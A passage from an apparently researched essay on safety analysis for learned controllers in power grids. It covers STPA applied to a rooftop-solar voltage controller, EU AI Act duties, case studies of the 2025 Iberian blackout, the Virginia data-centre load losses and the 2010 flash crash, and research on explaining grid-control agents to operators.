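| Wrong time or order | It lowers the tap after the panels have disconnected | About 204 volts (H1) |
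| Stopped too soon or applied too long | It goes on charging the battery at 5 kilowatts after the panels have disconnected | About 205 volts (H1) |

**Causal scenarios.** Last, the analyst works out why each of these might happen. Possible reasons include a broken controller, a bad rule, a harmful instruction from another controller and a wrong process model. A correct command may also fail to reach the equipment.

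In the late tap change, the meters, inverters and controller all follow their specifications. The meters report 257 volts. Before the controller acts, the inverters disconnect, and the street loses its 55 kilowatts of solar power and starts drawing 35 kilowatts. The voltage falls to about 210, which is still legal. The controller, working from readings several minutes old, then lowers the tap by 6 volts, which takes the street to about 204.

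The analysis leads to specific design constraints:

1. Before any tap change, a separate conventional program must calculate the voltage with all solar power off, and block the command if the result is below 207. Here it would block the change, and the controller would have to charge the battery or reduce solar output by about 5 kilowatts instead.
2. The battery must stop charging when the voltage at its own terminals falls below 210, whatever the controller commands.
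3. If readings from the far end are more than 30 seconds old, the tap must stay where it is and the inverters must return to their standard settings. This rules out meters that report every five minutes, so the utility needs a faster sensor.
4. The tap changer must report its measured position, because a command may fail to move it.
5. When the control room disconnects a section of line, a direct signal must stop the battery and inverters on it within two seconds, without passing through the learned controller.
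6. The controller must not change its own parameters in service, and engineers must test every new version in all the listed contexts.

The second constraint is needed only because the first created a new danger, since a charging battery adds to the load once the panels stop supplying power. This fits Perrow's argument that safety measures can create new hazards. But the arithmetic revealed the danger at the design stage, and the extra rule is simple. The third constraint is the kind of automatic fallback that the security agencies' December 2025 guidance recommends.

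### What a learned controller changes

An analyst cannot read a learned controller's process model directly. A neural network may have no part that corresponds to "the panels are connected", and explanation methods recover only some of the process model.

This makes only one part of STPA unreliable, the scenarios that explain why the controller issues a bad command. The hazards and unsafe control actions concern commands and their contexts, so they stay valid however the controller reaches its decisions. An engineer can assume that the controller might issue any command at any time and put the limits outside it, as the first five constraints do. These limits reduce performance. The first constraint, for example, blocks some tap changes that would have turned out well.

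Unfamiliar inputs are harder to deal with. Suppose the training data date from before the street had electric cars, when it never used more than 20 kilowatts. At the time, a late tap change left the voltage at about 217 volts, so the controller was not trained to avoid late changes. A check on the range of each input would detect a load of 35 kilowatts, but not an unfamiliar combination of ordinary values.

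Retraining can also invalidate the analysis, for example if engineers choose the reward badly. If they penalize the average deviation from 230 volts, a street with 49 houses at exactly 230 volts and one at 260 has an average error of just 0.6 volts. The analyst should therefore include training in the control structure, with the choice of data and reward as commands and test results as feedback.

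*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar error in medicine, where a model used the past cost of patients' care to measure how ill they were. Care for Black patients in the United States had cost less for equivalent conditions, so the model underestimated their needs. Kroll and colleagues argue that benchmark scores and resistance to disturbed inputs are necessary properties of a component but do not establish that a system is safe. They also think AI is less novel than its developers suppose and that established safety methods can assess it. Their evidence is mostly past disasters in which people knew of the danger and did not act, so it supports better management more directly than it supports STPA.

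### Adaptations to AI and electric power

In 2023, Yi Qi and colleagues surveyed about thirty efforts to adapt STPA to machine learning and found that these neglected how developers collect data and train models. Their own version, DeepSTPA, adds these stages to the control structure and examines a neural network layer by layer. They tried it on an automatic emergency brake for cars.

In 2025 Simon Mylius applied STPA to a published safety argument for advanced AI systems and concluded that it could find causes that a less structured analysis might miss. The same year Yining Hong, Christopher Timperley and Christian Kästner proposed that language models do part of the analysis under human supervision, because STPA takes a lot of time and depends heavily on experienced experts. These demonstrations on chosen examples show that engineers can apply the method to AI, but do not compare accident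 rates with and without it.

In 2015, David Rosewater and Adam Williams of Sandia National Laboratories used STPA to analyse a large lithium-ion battery for the grid. They found accident scenarios that a conventional probabilistic assessment had not identified, but said more research was needed to show whether STPA lowered costs or improved safety. The nuclear industry has more experience with the method. According to a study sponsored by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the industry began using STPA around 2011, and the regulator could use it to simplify its guidance on digital controls. Neither the battery nor the nuclear work concerned learned controllers, so a utility with a controller like the one on the solar street would have to combine two bodies of work that have developed separately.

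### Does STPA find more than older methods?

Engineers have two main older methods. In failure mode and effects analysis, they take each part, work out how it could fail and follow the consequences upwards. For the solar street, this would cover a dead meter or a jammed tap changer, but probably not the late tap change, in which no part fails. A fault tree starts from the accident and works down through the combinations of events that could cause it.

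An analyst who thinks of the late tap change can include it in a fault tree, but multiplying the probabilities as usual may understate the risk. Suppose the panels disconnect on one day in 100 and the controller lowers the tap on one day in 100. If the two events were independent, they would coincide on one day in 10,000. But high voltage triggers both, so they could coincide on almost one day in 100.

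Leveson and Thomas write that in all the comparisons their method, STPA, found every scenario that the older methods found and many more, at much lower cost. They add that in some cases only STPA found the cause of a real accident that the analysts had not been told about. But Leveson invented STPA, and their handbook gives no figures for these comparisons.

The best-known comparison is by the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which does research for the electricity industry. Its members had complained that traditional methods worked less well on digital controls. EPRI tried six approaches, including STPA. One of its cases was the system that pumps emergency cooling water into a reactor at high pressure. *Generating Executable Software Requirements Through Hazard Analysis*, a presentation that promotes STPA, lists this case as a blind study of which methods could identify the accident.

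In September 2013, EPRI's project manager, Ray Torok, described the work to the regulator's advisers (NRC transcript, *Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards Digital Instrumentation and Control Systems*, 2013). He said that software with faults can be perfectly safe if the rest of the plant contains their effects, and that fault-free software can still cause trouble if its requirements are wrong. He also guessed that starting from the accident could reduce a 1,000-page failure analysis to perhaps 100 pages.

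EPRI's research supports Leveson's criticism of the older methods better than it supports her claims for STPA. EPRI concluded that no single method was adequate for digital hazards. John Thomas, the handbook's other author, was also on EPRI's team at the 2013 meeting, so the comparison was not fully independent of STPA's promoters. A blind test on one system also cannot separate the quality of a method from the skill of the person using it.

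Another reason to doubt the older methods is that NRC staff examined six ways of applying failure mode and effects analysis to software and found no sound technical basis for requiring any of them. STPA is therefore probably better at finding harmful interactions between parts that are working correctly, but nobody has reliably measured how much better.

### No probabilities, and no guarantee of completeness

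STPA gives no probabilities. Leveson and Thomas consider this unavoidable, because software and people do not fail at random the way a bearing does. They also tell analysts to assume the worst case and to include dangers that already have a safeguard. This is a cautious way to find hazards, but a utility that could afford only three of the six constraints on the solar street could not use STPA to choose which three.

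The nuclear industry has tried to fill the gap by combining methods. Guidance from the Nuclear Energy Institute, NEI 20-07, pairs STPA with probabilistic risk assessment, and Sandia has put unsafe control actions into fault trees. The fault tree shows which combinations of events matter most. But engineers still need to estimate how often the software will issue the harmful command, and that estimate is hard to defend for a learned controller in rare conditions.

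Perrow would object more strongly that the analysis can miss contexts. Leveson and Thomas say that the four types of unsafe control action are provably complete, and they may be right, but nothing guarantees that the list of contexts is complete. If ten yes-or-no conditions matter on the solar street, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 contexts. With three commands and four types of error, that makes 12,288 combinations, which a computer can list. If there is an eleventh condition that nobody thought of, the true number is 24,576, and half of them are missing from the list.

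Practitioners know that the results of STPA depend heavily on the analyst. In *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, Thomas (2025) presents a more formal procedure for the last step, partly because beginners get stuck and reviewers need a way to find gaps. A formal procedure makes analysts less likely to forget something on the list, but it can't add a condition that none of the participants know about.

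Leveson has a good reply, which is that engineers don't need to foresee every route to a hazard if they can block the hazard itself. The signal that stops the battery when the control room disconnects a line protects repair workers even when the hazard has a cause that nobody imagined. This approach works best where a simple device can put the system in a safe state. It works less well for voltage, because both too much and too little are dangerous and most actions that correct one can cause the other. Perrow's argument is therefore strongest for hazards like these, and STPA has weakened it elsewhere.

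### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, is the main law on the subject. It classes AI as high-risk if its maker intends it as a safety component in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Under the Act, safety components include any part whose failure endangers people or property.

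It is unclear whether the solar street's controller qualifies as a safety component. Its failure could damage equipment, which suggests that it does. But the Act's preamble describes safety components of infrastructure as systems that directly protect the infrastructure and are not needed for it to function. Its examples are water pressure monitors and fire alarm controls in data centres. A company could argue that voltage control is part of running the network normally. Under that interpretation, a program that only monitors for danger would be subject to stricter rules than the one that runs the street.

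The provider of a high-risk system must manage the system's risks throughout its life, use suitable and representative data, keep technical records and logs, and design the system so that people can oversee it. The system must also be appropriately accurate, robust and secure against cyberattacks. For infrastructure, the provider normally checks its own compliance, without an outside body. If a serious incident causes grave and irreversible disruption to critical infrastructure, the provider must report it within two days of learning of it.

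The Act does not prescribe STPA or any other method of analysis. It requires providers to manage risks that are known or "reasonably foreseeable". Inverters are designed to disconnect the panels, so a provider who never asked what happens when they do would find it hard to call the result unforeseeable. But the duty would largely exclude true system accidents in Perrow's sense.

Retraining that substantially modifies a system requires a new assessment, but changes that the provider planned and documented at the first assessment do not count as substantial. This exemption is practical for routine updates. It also lets a provider approve future versions in advance, although STPA would require a new analysis of how each one behaves.

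These duties on high-risk systems do not apply yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but an amending law that came into force on 27 July postponed them, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They will now apply to infrastructure from 2 December 2027 and to AI built into products already covered by EU safety law from 2 August 2028. Systems in service before the duties begin are generally exempt until their design changes significantly, so a utility that installs a controller in 2027 could run it for years outside these rules.

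The United States has no comparable federal law. NERC's mandatory reliability standards apply to the high-voltage grid whether or not its operators use AI, but federal law excludes local distribution, where the solar street's controller would work. A 2025 Montana law requires anyone who lets AI control critical infrastructure to write a risk management policy, but allows them to do so after the system is running.

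## Whether recent failures of automated systems were normal accidents

After a failure, Perrow would expect investigators to find an unforeseen combination of faults. High-reliability theorists would expect them to find warnings that staff had ignored, and Leveson would expect a safety limit that nobody had enforced. Official investigations of a blackout, a sudden loss of demand and a stock market crash give enough detail to compare these expectations. In all three, fast automation spread the trouble by following fixed rules, and investigators identified no cause that involved AI.

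### Four questions to ask about an incident

Perrow's definition of a system accident can be turned into four questions:

1. Did several failures interact? There must be at least two, and the system must have been able to survive each of them alone.
2. Had designers foreseen the interaction? The answer is yes if someone responsible for the design or its rules had described the combination, even if nobody acted on it.
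3. Could operators understand it in time? They needed a correct picture while they could still do something useful.
4. Did a lack of slack prevent recovery? The answer is yes if more time, stock or substitutes would have let people stop the disturbance.

In a system accident, the answers are yes, no, no and yes. Fixing the criteria in advance limits the circular reasoning that Hopkins complained about, but two of the questions still leave room for judgement. Perrow counted bad designs and procedures as failures, so by his definition the answer to the first question is yes for almost any incident. Foresight, which the second question concerns, is a matter of degree, since an engineer may know that high voltage is dangerous without knowing which plants will disconnect in what order. On a strict reading, the answer to the second question is yes even for Three Mile Island, because Michelson had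 described the interaction beforehand.

### Spain and Portugal, 28 April 2025

Shortly after 12:33 p.m. on 28 April 2025, the power grids of mainland Spain and Portugal collapsed. More than 50 million people lost electricity, and some parts of Spain were without it for 16 hours. A panel of 49 experts investigated for ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's transmission grid operators. The panel's briefing, *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), describes the blackout as Europe's most severe in over 20 years and the first ever caused by excessive voltage. Earlier cascading blackouts, including the North American one of 2003, had spread mainly through overloaded lines.

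The explanation depends on reactive power, which flows back and forth between the grid and its equipment without doing useful work. Engineers measure it in megavars. Equipment that supplies reactive power raises the voltage nearby, and equipment that absorbs it lowers the voltage. A transmission line does both, and its net supply is roughly

Q = B × V² − X × I²

V is the voltage, I is the current, and B and X are fixed properties of the line. Suppose a line supplies 100 megavars and absorbs 80. If its current halves, it absorbs only a quarter as much, or 20 megavars, so its net supply rises from 20 to 80 megavars. Lightly loaded lines therefore raise the voltage.

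Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* summarizes the panel's timeline, and *The Iberian Blackout* (Albustami and Taha, 2025) adds figures for reactive power.

| Time | Event | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| 12:03–12:22 | Power oscillates across the grid twice, and operators cut exports and reconnect lines | The oscillations die down, but the voltage rises |
| 12:32:00–12:32:48 | Large renewable plants reduce their output by about 500 megawatts | They absorb about 100 megavars less |
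| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects 355 megawatts of generation | The grid loses another 165 megavars of absorption |
| 12:33:16 | 727 megawatts of solar generation disconnect near Badajoz | The voltage rises again |
| 12:33:17–12:33:18 | Another 928 megawatts of wind and solar disconnect in several provinces | The cascade is beyond control |
| 12:33:19–12:33:24 | Spain and Portugal fall out of step with the rest of Europe, and the last links to France disconnect | Both grids collapse |

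Spain required renewable plants to absorb reactive power in a fixed proportion to their output, regardless of voltage. At a typical setting of about 0.2, a plant that cut its output by 500 megawatts also absorbed 100 megavars less, even if the voltage was already too high.

Several failures clearly interacted, and the panel judged that none of them would have brought the grid down alone. Some plants' protection systems disconnected them at lower voltages than the rules allowed, and some did so without the delay that would have let a brief spike pass. Several large conventional generators provided the required level of voltage support less than 75 per cent of the time.

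Operators also had no realistic chance of understanding the cascade as it happened. When the Granada transformer disconnected, the 400-kilovolt network there was at 417.9 kilovolts, below the 420 that most of Europe treats as the upper limit. Albustami and Taha explain that many plants' protection systems respond to the voltage inside the plant or on its local network, which control rooms generally don't monitor. Operators also had little view of rooftop solar systems, many of which disconnected too. The panel concluded that manual control was in any case too slow for the last 38 seconds.

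The lack of slack is less clear-cut, because Spain had spare equipment that it could not use in time. Minutes earlier, when the oscillations made the voltage dip, operators had switched off some of the shunt reactors, which are large coils that absorb reactive power. At 12:32 about 58 per cent of the reactors' capacity was in use, and staff had to connect the rest by hand. The rules also left very little margin, because Spain allowed its network to reach 435 kilovolts on occasion, while generators had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440, depending on their age.

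Automatic load shedding, the final safeguard, worked as designed but did not help. It is meant for shortages of generation, when cutting off customers restores the balance between supply and demand. Here the problem was high voltage, and cutting off customers raises the voltage further by reducing the flow on the lines. This supports Perrow's warning that a safeguard can make an unfamiliar accident worse.

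The answer to the second question counts most against calling the blackout a normal accident. The exact sequence was new, but engineers had already identified the main causes. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026) describes the blackout as the first of its kind. But according to the UK Energy Research Centre's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026), the Spanish grid operator, Red Eléctrica, had already recognized that renewable plants gave too little voltage support and was waiting for its regulator to approve new rules. The panel also found the root causes remarkably similar to those of a 2024 incident in southeast Europe.

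Albustami and Taha tested whether software could have detected the danger in advance. For each possible event, their program calculates the voltage that every protection device would measure over the next few moments, and it flags events that would make more plants disconnect. It flagged every such event in their simulations, including those on a 2,000-node grid designed to reproduce the Spanish cascade. This shows that engineers could have calculated the interaction. But Albustami and Taha built that grid knowing how the blackout had happened, so their result doesn't show that anyone would have thought to do the calculation beforehand.

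High-reliability theorists could point out that voltages had been unusually variable since the morning. They would also welcome the panel's proposal that operators investigate whenever a generator disconnects unexpectedly in normal operation. But control room staff did much of what these theorists recommend. The staff noticed the oscillations and damped them by following a procedure that the Spanish and French operators had agreed on.

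Leveson's account fits the record best. Many renewable plants did exactly what Spanish rules required, but those rules were wrong. The missing constraints were that large plants must respond to the voltage itself and must stay connected when it rises well above its normal range. ENTSO-E considers the technology for its recommendations already available, and UKERC argues that the conditions "should not have been unexpected or unmanageable". Perrow's theory describes the final minute and a half well, but better rules could have prevented those events.

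This judgement depends on an incomplete record. WattClarity's *Final Report released ‘Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal’* (2026) highlights passages where the panel admits it could not establish why some generators disconnected, because their owners had no fault recordings. Many clocks were also too poorly synchronized to show the exact order of events.

### Northern Virginia, July 2024

At about 7 p.m. on 10 July 2024, a device that protects against lightning failed and caused a permanent short circuit on a 230-kilovolt line. NERC's *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* gives the fault's location only as the eastern grid, while PJM identifies the area as Dominion Energy's in Virginia. Many short circuits clear by themselves, so the line's controls tried to reconnect it three times from each end, and each attempt renewed the short circuit. Voltage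 dipped six times within 82 seconds, never for longer than 66 milliseconds. The protection system cleared every short circuit correctly.

Nearby data centres also responded automatically. When the voltage dips, a data centre switches to batteries and normally returns to the grid moments later. But at some sites, if the controls count several dips in a short time, typically three within a minute, they move the whole site to backup power until someone reconnects it by hand. Bauer (2025), in *Large Load Disturbance & Industry Efforts*, a presentation for NERC, calls this "3 strikes you're out". The third dip came 16 seconds after the first, and about 1,260 megawatts of demand disappeared at that moment. The total loss reached about 1,500 megawatts, all from data centres.

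The grid coped easily. Frequency peaked at 60.047 hertz and returned to normal in about four minutes. Local voltage rose to 7 per cent above nominal, and operators lowered it by switching off equipment that had been supporting it.

This incident was a near miss at most, and it fits Perrow's definition poorly. Only one part failed, and the controls on the line and at the data centres worked as intended. The incident therefore involved multiple failures only if two sensible but incompatible rules count as failures. Grid operators had not anticipated the interaction, and NERC had to consult the data centres' owners to explain it, but the grid had enough slack to recover.

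The incident is close to a textbook case for Leveson. As on the street with rooftop solar, two sets of controls responded to the same voltage without communicating, and nobody had compared their rules. Once someone compares them, the remedies are simple. For example, if the line had waited more than a minute before its second attempt to reconnect, the data centres would have counted only two dips in that minute. But the line would also stay out of service longer after a fault that had cleared by itself.

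### The repeat in July 2026

High-reliability theorists want organizations to learn from near misses, and NERC published its review within six months. Even so, about 1,500 megawatts disconnected in the same area on 17 February 2025. In January of the following year, NERC (2026) published another review, about cryptocurrency mines, which are also sensitive to dips in voltage.

At 7:56 a.m. on 22 July 2026, a mechanical failure took another 230-kilovolt line in Northern Virginia out of service, and data centres withdrew 2,970 megawatts of demand. This raised the voltage, which caused a second group of data centres to withdraw 1,099 megawatts. In the Spanish cascade, too, each disconnection had raised the voltage and caused the next. PJM puts the total at about 3,800 megawatts, slightly less than the sum of these preliminary figures, and calls the event the largest of its kind in PJM's history.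 Its operators brought the imbalance back within limits in nine minutes.

Power Magazine pointed out that the basic problem was already known by then, because NERC had investigated the same type of failure and published its findings. But NERC lacked authority over data centres, since its reliability standards do not apply to them. Only six days before the event, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission had ordered NERC to write the first standards for data centres. These are due by 31 December 2026, but PJM expects the requirement that data centres stay connected through voltage dips to follow in 2027.

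NERC studied its near misses much as high-reliability theory recommends, but it could not make the data centres' owners change their settings. The 2026 event therefore supports Leveson's approach even more strongly than the 2024 event does, because her control diagrams include regulators and would show that nobody had the power to enforce this limit.

### The US stock market, 6 May 2010

On 6 May 2010, American share indices were already down more than 4 per cent when they fell another 5 to 6 per cent within minutes and then recovered almost as fast. The SEC and CFTC, the main US regulators of shares and futures, investigated together and reported at the end of September.

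They traced the fall to a large investor that began selling 75,000 E-Mini contracts, futures that track the S&P 500 share index, at 2:32 p.m. The contracts were worth about $4.1 billion, and the apparent purpose was to hedge shares that the investor owned, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. A passage of the official report that Mother Jones (2010) quoted gives the rule that the selling program followed:

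contracts to sell per minute = 0.09 × contracts traded in the previous minute

Each minute, the program sold contracts equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. This rule treated heavy trading as a sign that there were plenty of buyers. High-frequency traders, whose own programs buy and sell within seconds, absorbed the first sales and then began passing the contracts to one another. If this trading raised the volume from 20,000 contracts a minute to 60,000, the program would increase its sales from 1,800 to 5,400, although no new long-term buyer had appeared.

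The regulators found that in the 14 seconds starting at 2:45:13, the high-frequency traders traded more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold. On the day of the crash, the investor sold 75,000 contracts in about 20 minutes. In a sale at least as large in the previous twelve months, the same investor had taken more than five hours to sell the first 75,000, trading manually as well as with programs that took price into account.

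At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the futures exchange paused trading for five seconds. Buyers returned, and the price of the futures began to recover. The disruption lasted longer in individual shares, because many firms' programs had stopped trading when prices looked wrong. With hardly any serious offers left, some shares sold for a penny and others for $100,000.

Of the three cases, this one comes closest to a normal accident. Several programs interacted, and each might have been harmless in a calmer market or without the others. The regulators presented the interaction between selling programs and trading algorithms as a lesson of that day in their summary, which the blog Misunderstood Finance (2010) reprinted. They took nearly five months to explain events that traders had only minutes to understand, and their explanation was still incomplete. In 2015, American prosecutors charged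 Navinder Sarao, a London-based trader, with manipulating the same futures market, including on the day of the crash, and he pleaded guilty the next year.

High-reliability theory is hard to reconcile with this case because the firms that prudently stopped their programs made the crash worse, an effect Min and Borch described. Leveson's supporters would ask why a program selling $4.1 billion of futures had no price limit. A limit would have stopped the sales whatever had caused the fall, and the exchange's pause worked in much the same way, without anyone diagnosing the problem. The record therefore supports Perrow's explanation of why people failed to see the crash coming and Leveson's approach to stopping one, at least in a system that can be paused.

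### Failures involving learned controllers

The rules behind all three cases were simple: absorb reactive power in proportion to output, leave the grid after three dips, sell 9 per cent of the volume. Engineers could read each rule and still miss how it would interact with others, so this kind of surprise does not require opaque software. A learned controller could make such interactions harder to find, because nobody could look up its rule. It could also respond better than a fixed rule if its training covered the right conditions. Which effect would be larger cannot be determined from these three cases.

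Learned software made an infrastructure failure worse in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, when a power failure put many traffic lights out of action. Waymo's driverless taxis, which rely heavily on learned models, treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask remote staff to confirm that it is safe to go. So many cars asked at once that the replies were delayed, and Waymo acknowledged that its waiting cars added to the congestion. It also said that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, so most of them evidently coped. The software did not cause the power failure, and the bottleneck was the human check. But one event prompted many cars to ask for help at the same time, much as one fault affected many data centres in Virginia.

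Public records are a poor guide to whether learned controllers have caused similar trouble on power grids. Suppose that 200 of them have each run in closed loop for two years, which makes 400 system-years, and that each causes a notable failure once in 100 years on average. That gives four expected failures. If investigators trace and publish one failure in ten, the expected number of published cases is 0.4, and the chance of finding none is

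e^(−0.4) ≈ 0.67

Even a thorough search would then have a two-in-three chance of finding nothing, although the controllers were failing regularly. With 20,000 system-years and the same rates, the expected number of published cases would be 20, and finding none would be strong evidence that the true failure rate was lower. Learned control of the high-voltage grid is still so rare that the smaller example is probably more realistic.

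The assumption that most failures go unpublished or untraced is also realistic. The European Union will not require reports of serious incidents involving high-risk AI in infrastructure until December 2027, and voluntary databases of AI incidents depend largely on news reports. Even a formal investigation can miss the software's role. In Spain, 208 megawatts of small wind and solar plants reduced their output quickly or disconnected in the minute before the cascade, and the panel could not establish why. Nothing suggests that learned software was responsible, but if it was, the surviving records might not show it. A lack of reported cases would mean little unless regulators knew how many learned controllers are in service and owners kept synchronized logs of which software issued each command.

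## Whether operators can diagnose what a learned controller is doing

Williams and Yampolskiy attribute a loss of understanding to AI. This can mean that an operator does not know why a learned controller chose an action, under what conditions the controller will fail, or how the action will affect the rest of the system.

Suppose two power stations supply 150 and 100 megawatts to a substation, and two lines carry the power away. If all four connect to the same busbar, a metal bar that joins equipment, the first line might carry 170 megawatts and the second 80. The first line can carry only 160. A controller can remove the overload by connecting the larger station and the first line to one busbar, and the smaller station and the second line to another. The lines then carry 150 and 100 megawatts.

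This action is easy to explain, because the first line was at 106 per cent of its limit. Predicting when the action will fail is harder. If the larger station never produced more than 160 megawatts in the training data, the controller may make the same move on a day when the station produces 165, and the line will stay overloaded. The action also affects the rest of the grid. Each station now depends on a single line, so a short circuit on the first line would disconnect 150 megawatts of generation, perhaps while another plant was already out of service. Most explanation methods deal with the controller's reasons, but normal accidents arise from side effects like this one.

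### How a grid controller chooses its switches

The best public evidence on learned grid control comes from Learning to Run a Power Network, a series of competitions that the French grid operator RTE backed between 2019 and 2023. Each entry is an agent, a program that controls a simulated grid in five-minute steps to prevent a blackout. It can rearrange the connections inside substations, disconnect or reconnect lines and, in most editions, change generator output.

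Rearranging connections costs almost nothing, but the number of options is enormous. Marchesini, Donnot and colleagues (2025), in *RL2Grid*, a set of test problems designed with grid operators, give the number of possible rearrangements at a substation with two busbars as

N = 2^(L + G + D − 1) − 2^(G + D) − 1

L is the number of lines, G the number of generators and D the number of connections to customers. With four lines, two generators and one customer connection, N is 64 − 8 − 1 = 55. In larger grids, N can exceed 65,000 for a single substation.

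The 2020 competition used all or part of a standard test grid with 118 substations. *Learning to run a Power Network Challenge* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021) reports that the organizers ran each agent through 24 weeks. For each week, an agent scored −100 for an immediate blackout, 0 for matching an agent that did nothing, and 80 for completing the week, with up to 20 more points for reducing costs. A team from the Chinese company Baidu won both tracks, averaging 59 points on the track where an opponent disconnected busy lines and 51 on the track where the share of renewable power varied.

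Most of the leading agents chose their actions in roughly the same way:

1. While no line is close to its limit, the agent does nothing, reconnects lines or restores the usual layout.
2. When a line nears its limit, a neural network ranks the actions on a shortlist of up to 1,000.
3. The agent simulates the most promising actions on the present state of the grid.
4. It takes the action with the best simulated result.

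The top ten teams on each track all simulated actions before taking them. The agent that came second on the renewable power track used no machine learning, only simulations of 200 preselected actions.

These agents can surprise operators because they combine switches in unfamiliar ways. More than 70 per cent of the leading agents' interventions were a single change at one substation, but one agent made up to 15 changes in a row, at up to seven substations. The first change in such a sequence may look pointless to an operator who cannot see the rest. Operators also tend to choose layouts from past practice, and Marchesini and colleagues write that operators prefer to keep the starting layout in normal conditions. *Power Grid Control with Graph-Based Distributed Reinforcement Learning* (2025) states that the main advantage of such agents is discovering cheap actions that dispatchers don't know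 or aren't used to. Operators' experience may therefore help them least in judging the agents' most valuable actions.

Agents have improved since 2020, at least on small grids. *Learning to Run Power Networks* (Zetto, Schäfer and Huang, 2026) adapted AlphaZero, a board-game method that searches through sequences of future moves before choosing one. On a grid with 14 substations, the best version kept the power on for an average of 98.4 per cent of a 28-day run. An agent that did nothing lasted about three days. If the failed runs ended halfway on average, about 3 per cent of runs ended in a blackout. A version that searched without guidance from a neural network lasted 90 per cent of the run. Much of the agent's skill therefore comes from simulating the grid's physics, which engineers can inspect.

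Learned controllers do much worse on larger grids. Marchesini and colleagues tested standard learning methods, and the best one kept a 14-substation grid running for 99 per cent of a month. On grids with 36 and 118 substations, the best results were between 19 and 29 per cent. The researchers limited training to 48 hours, so these figures don't show the most that learned control can do. Real transmission grids can have thousands of nodes, so success on 14 substations is weak evidence that learned control would work on them.

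### Three ways to explain an agent

Feature attribution estimates how much each input affects the agent's decisions. One version, permutation importance, shuffles the values of a single input across many recorded situations:

importance of an input = performance with the true values − performance with that input shuffled

If shuffling the load readings from line 11 makes the agent perform much worse, the agent relies on them. But if two meters give nearly the same reading, shuffling one may change little even though the agent depends on the pair. Operators also can't tell from this test what will happen to the grid after the agent acts.

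A second approach trains a simpler model, such as a decision tree, to copy the agent. In *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control*, Dmitruka and Freivalds (2026) trained a neural network to control a 14-substation grid and recorded its actions whenever a line was above 85 per cent of its limit. They fitted a tree with 100 possible endpoints to these records. Each branch is a test an engineer can read, such as whether a piece of equipment is on a particular busbar.

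The tree chose the same action as the network in 78.3 per cent of the test situations, so an operator who used it to predict the network would be wrong in more than one stressed situation in five. Feature attribution showed that the network depended mainly on how heavily the lines were loaded, while the tree depended mainly on which busbar each piece of equipment was connected to. The tree can therefore mislead operators about the network's decisions, even if it explains its own clearly.

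The tree was the better controller, however, completing 59 of 100 three-week runs, compared with 37 for the network and 3 for an agent that did nothing. Dmitruka and Freivalds suggest this was partly because the network was not fully trained. The result supports a third approach, in which the readable model replaces the network and an engineer can trace every decision exactly. But readable rules can still be bad. In one run, the tree pushed a line above 120 per cent of its limit.

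Engineers can also try to make a learned controller more predictable by penalizing forbidden actions during training. Marchesini and colleagues did this with limits on overloads and lost supply. The resulting agents ran the grid worse and broke the overload limits more severely than agents trained without the limits. A separate program that blocks dangerous commands, like the one on the street with rooftop solar, is easier to check.

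Newer tools use language models to explain each step in words. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (2026) argues that operators need to see the assumptions and calculations behind a recommendation, and describes assistants that display their plans and the results of power-flow software. An engineer can check those results by repeating the calculation. A fluent explanation without them may not describe how the assistant actually reached its recommendation.

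### Whether explanations help people

There appears to be no published test of whether grid operators can use explanations to catch a learned controller's mistakes. The nearest evidence comes from other tasks. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019), Andrew Anderson and colleagues had 124 people watch a learned agent play a simple strategy game. One group saw which parts of the screen influenced the agent, another saw what rewards it expected from each action, a third saw both and a fourth saw neither. Only the group that saw both understood the agent significantly better than the group without explanations.

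Understanding a model does not necessarily help people correct it. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), by Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, reports experiments in which 3,800 participants estimated apartment prices with a model's help. People who could see the workings of a simple model were better at predicting its estimates. But seeing the workings made people worse at noticing the model's large mistakes on unusual apartments, perhaps because they had too much information to take in. This is discouraging for control rooms, where unusual cases matter most, though dispatchers are experts and might do better than members of the public.

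Many studies measure trust, which is a poor substitute for diagnosis because more trust helps only if the advice is right. *Engaging with AI* (2025) compared several designs for decision support and found that people trusted plain written explanations more than a design that asked them for feedback (p = 0.004) or one that asked them questions (p = 0.024).

*Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection* (2026) describes a more useful measure. Researchers record a person's decision before and after the AI gives advice, and check how often people abandon a correct judgement for a wrong recommendation. Suppose dispatchers are initially right and the AI is wrong in 40 cases. If they keep their answer in 30 of those cases when the AI gives no explanation, but in only 20 when it gives one, the explanation has done harm, even if they say they understand the AI better.

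Researchers could run such a test on GridOptions, which offers grid operators several plans for relieving overloaded lines over the next 24 hours and leaves the decision to them. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025) notes that the tool still needs measures of its uncertainty and robustness. These measures would help operators judge when a plan might fail, which an explanation of the plan may not do.

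### Accidents caused by one false assumption

Perrow's theory requires several failures to interact, but a learned controller could cause an accident without any part breaking. In *Anatomy of a Disaster* (2010), the sociologist John Downer describes a similar type of accident, the epistemic accident, which happens because a technical assumption turns out to be false, although engineers had good reasons to believe it.

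His example is Aloha Airlines Flight 243. On 28 April 1988, the Boeing 737 lost about five and a half metres of its fuselage at 24,000 feet, and a flight attendant died. Boeing had designed the skin to contain cracks of up to 40 inches (about a metre). Engineers knew that tiny cracks formed around the rivets, but they believed that no crack could grow from an undetectable size to 40 inches between inspections. On this aircraft, salt water had entered badly bonded joints, and a row of tiny cracks suddenly joined into a long one.

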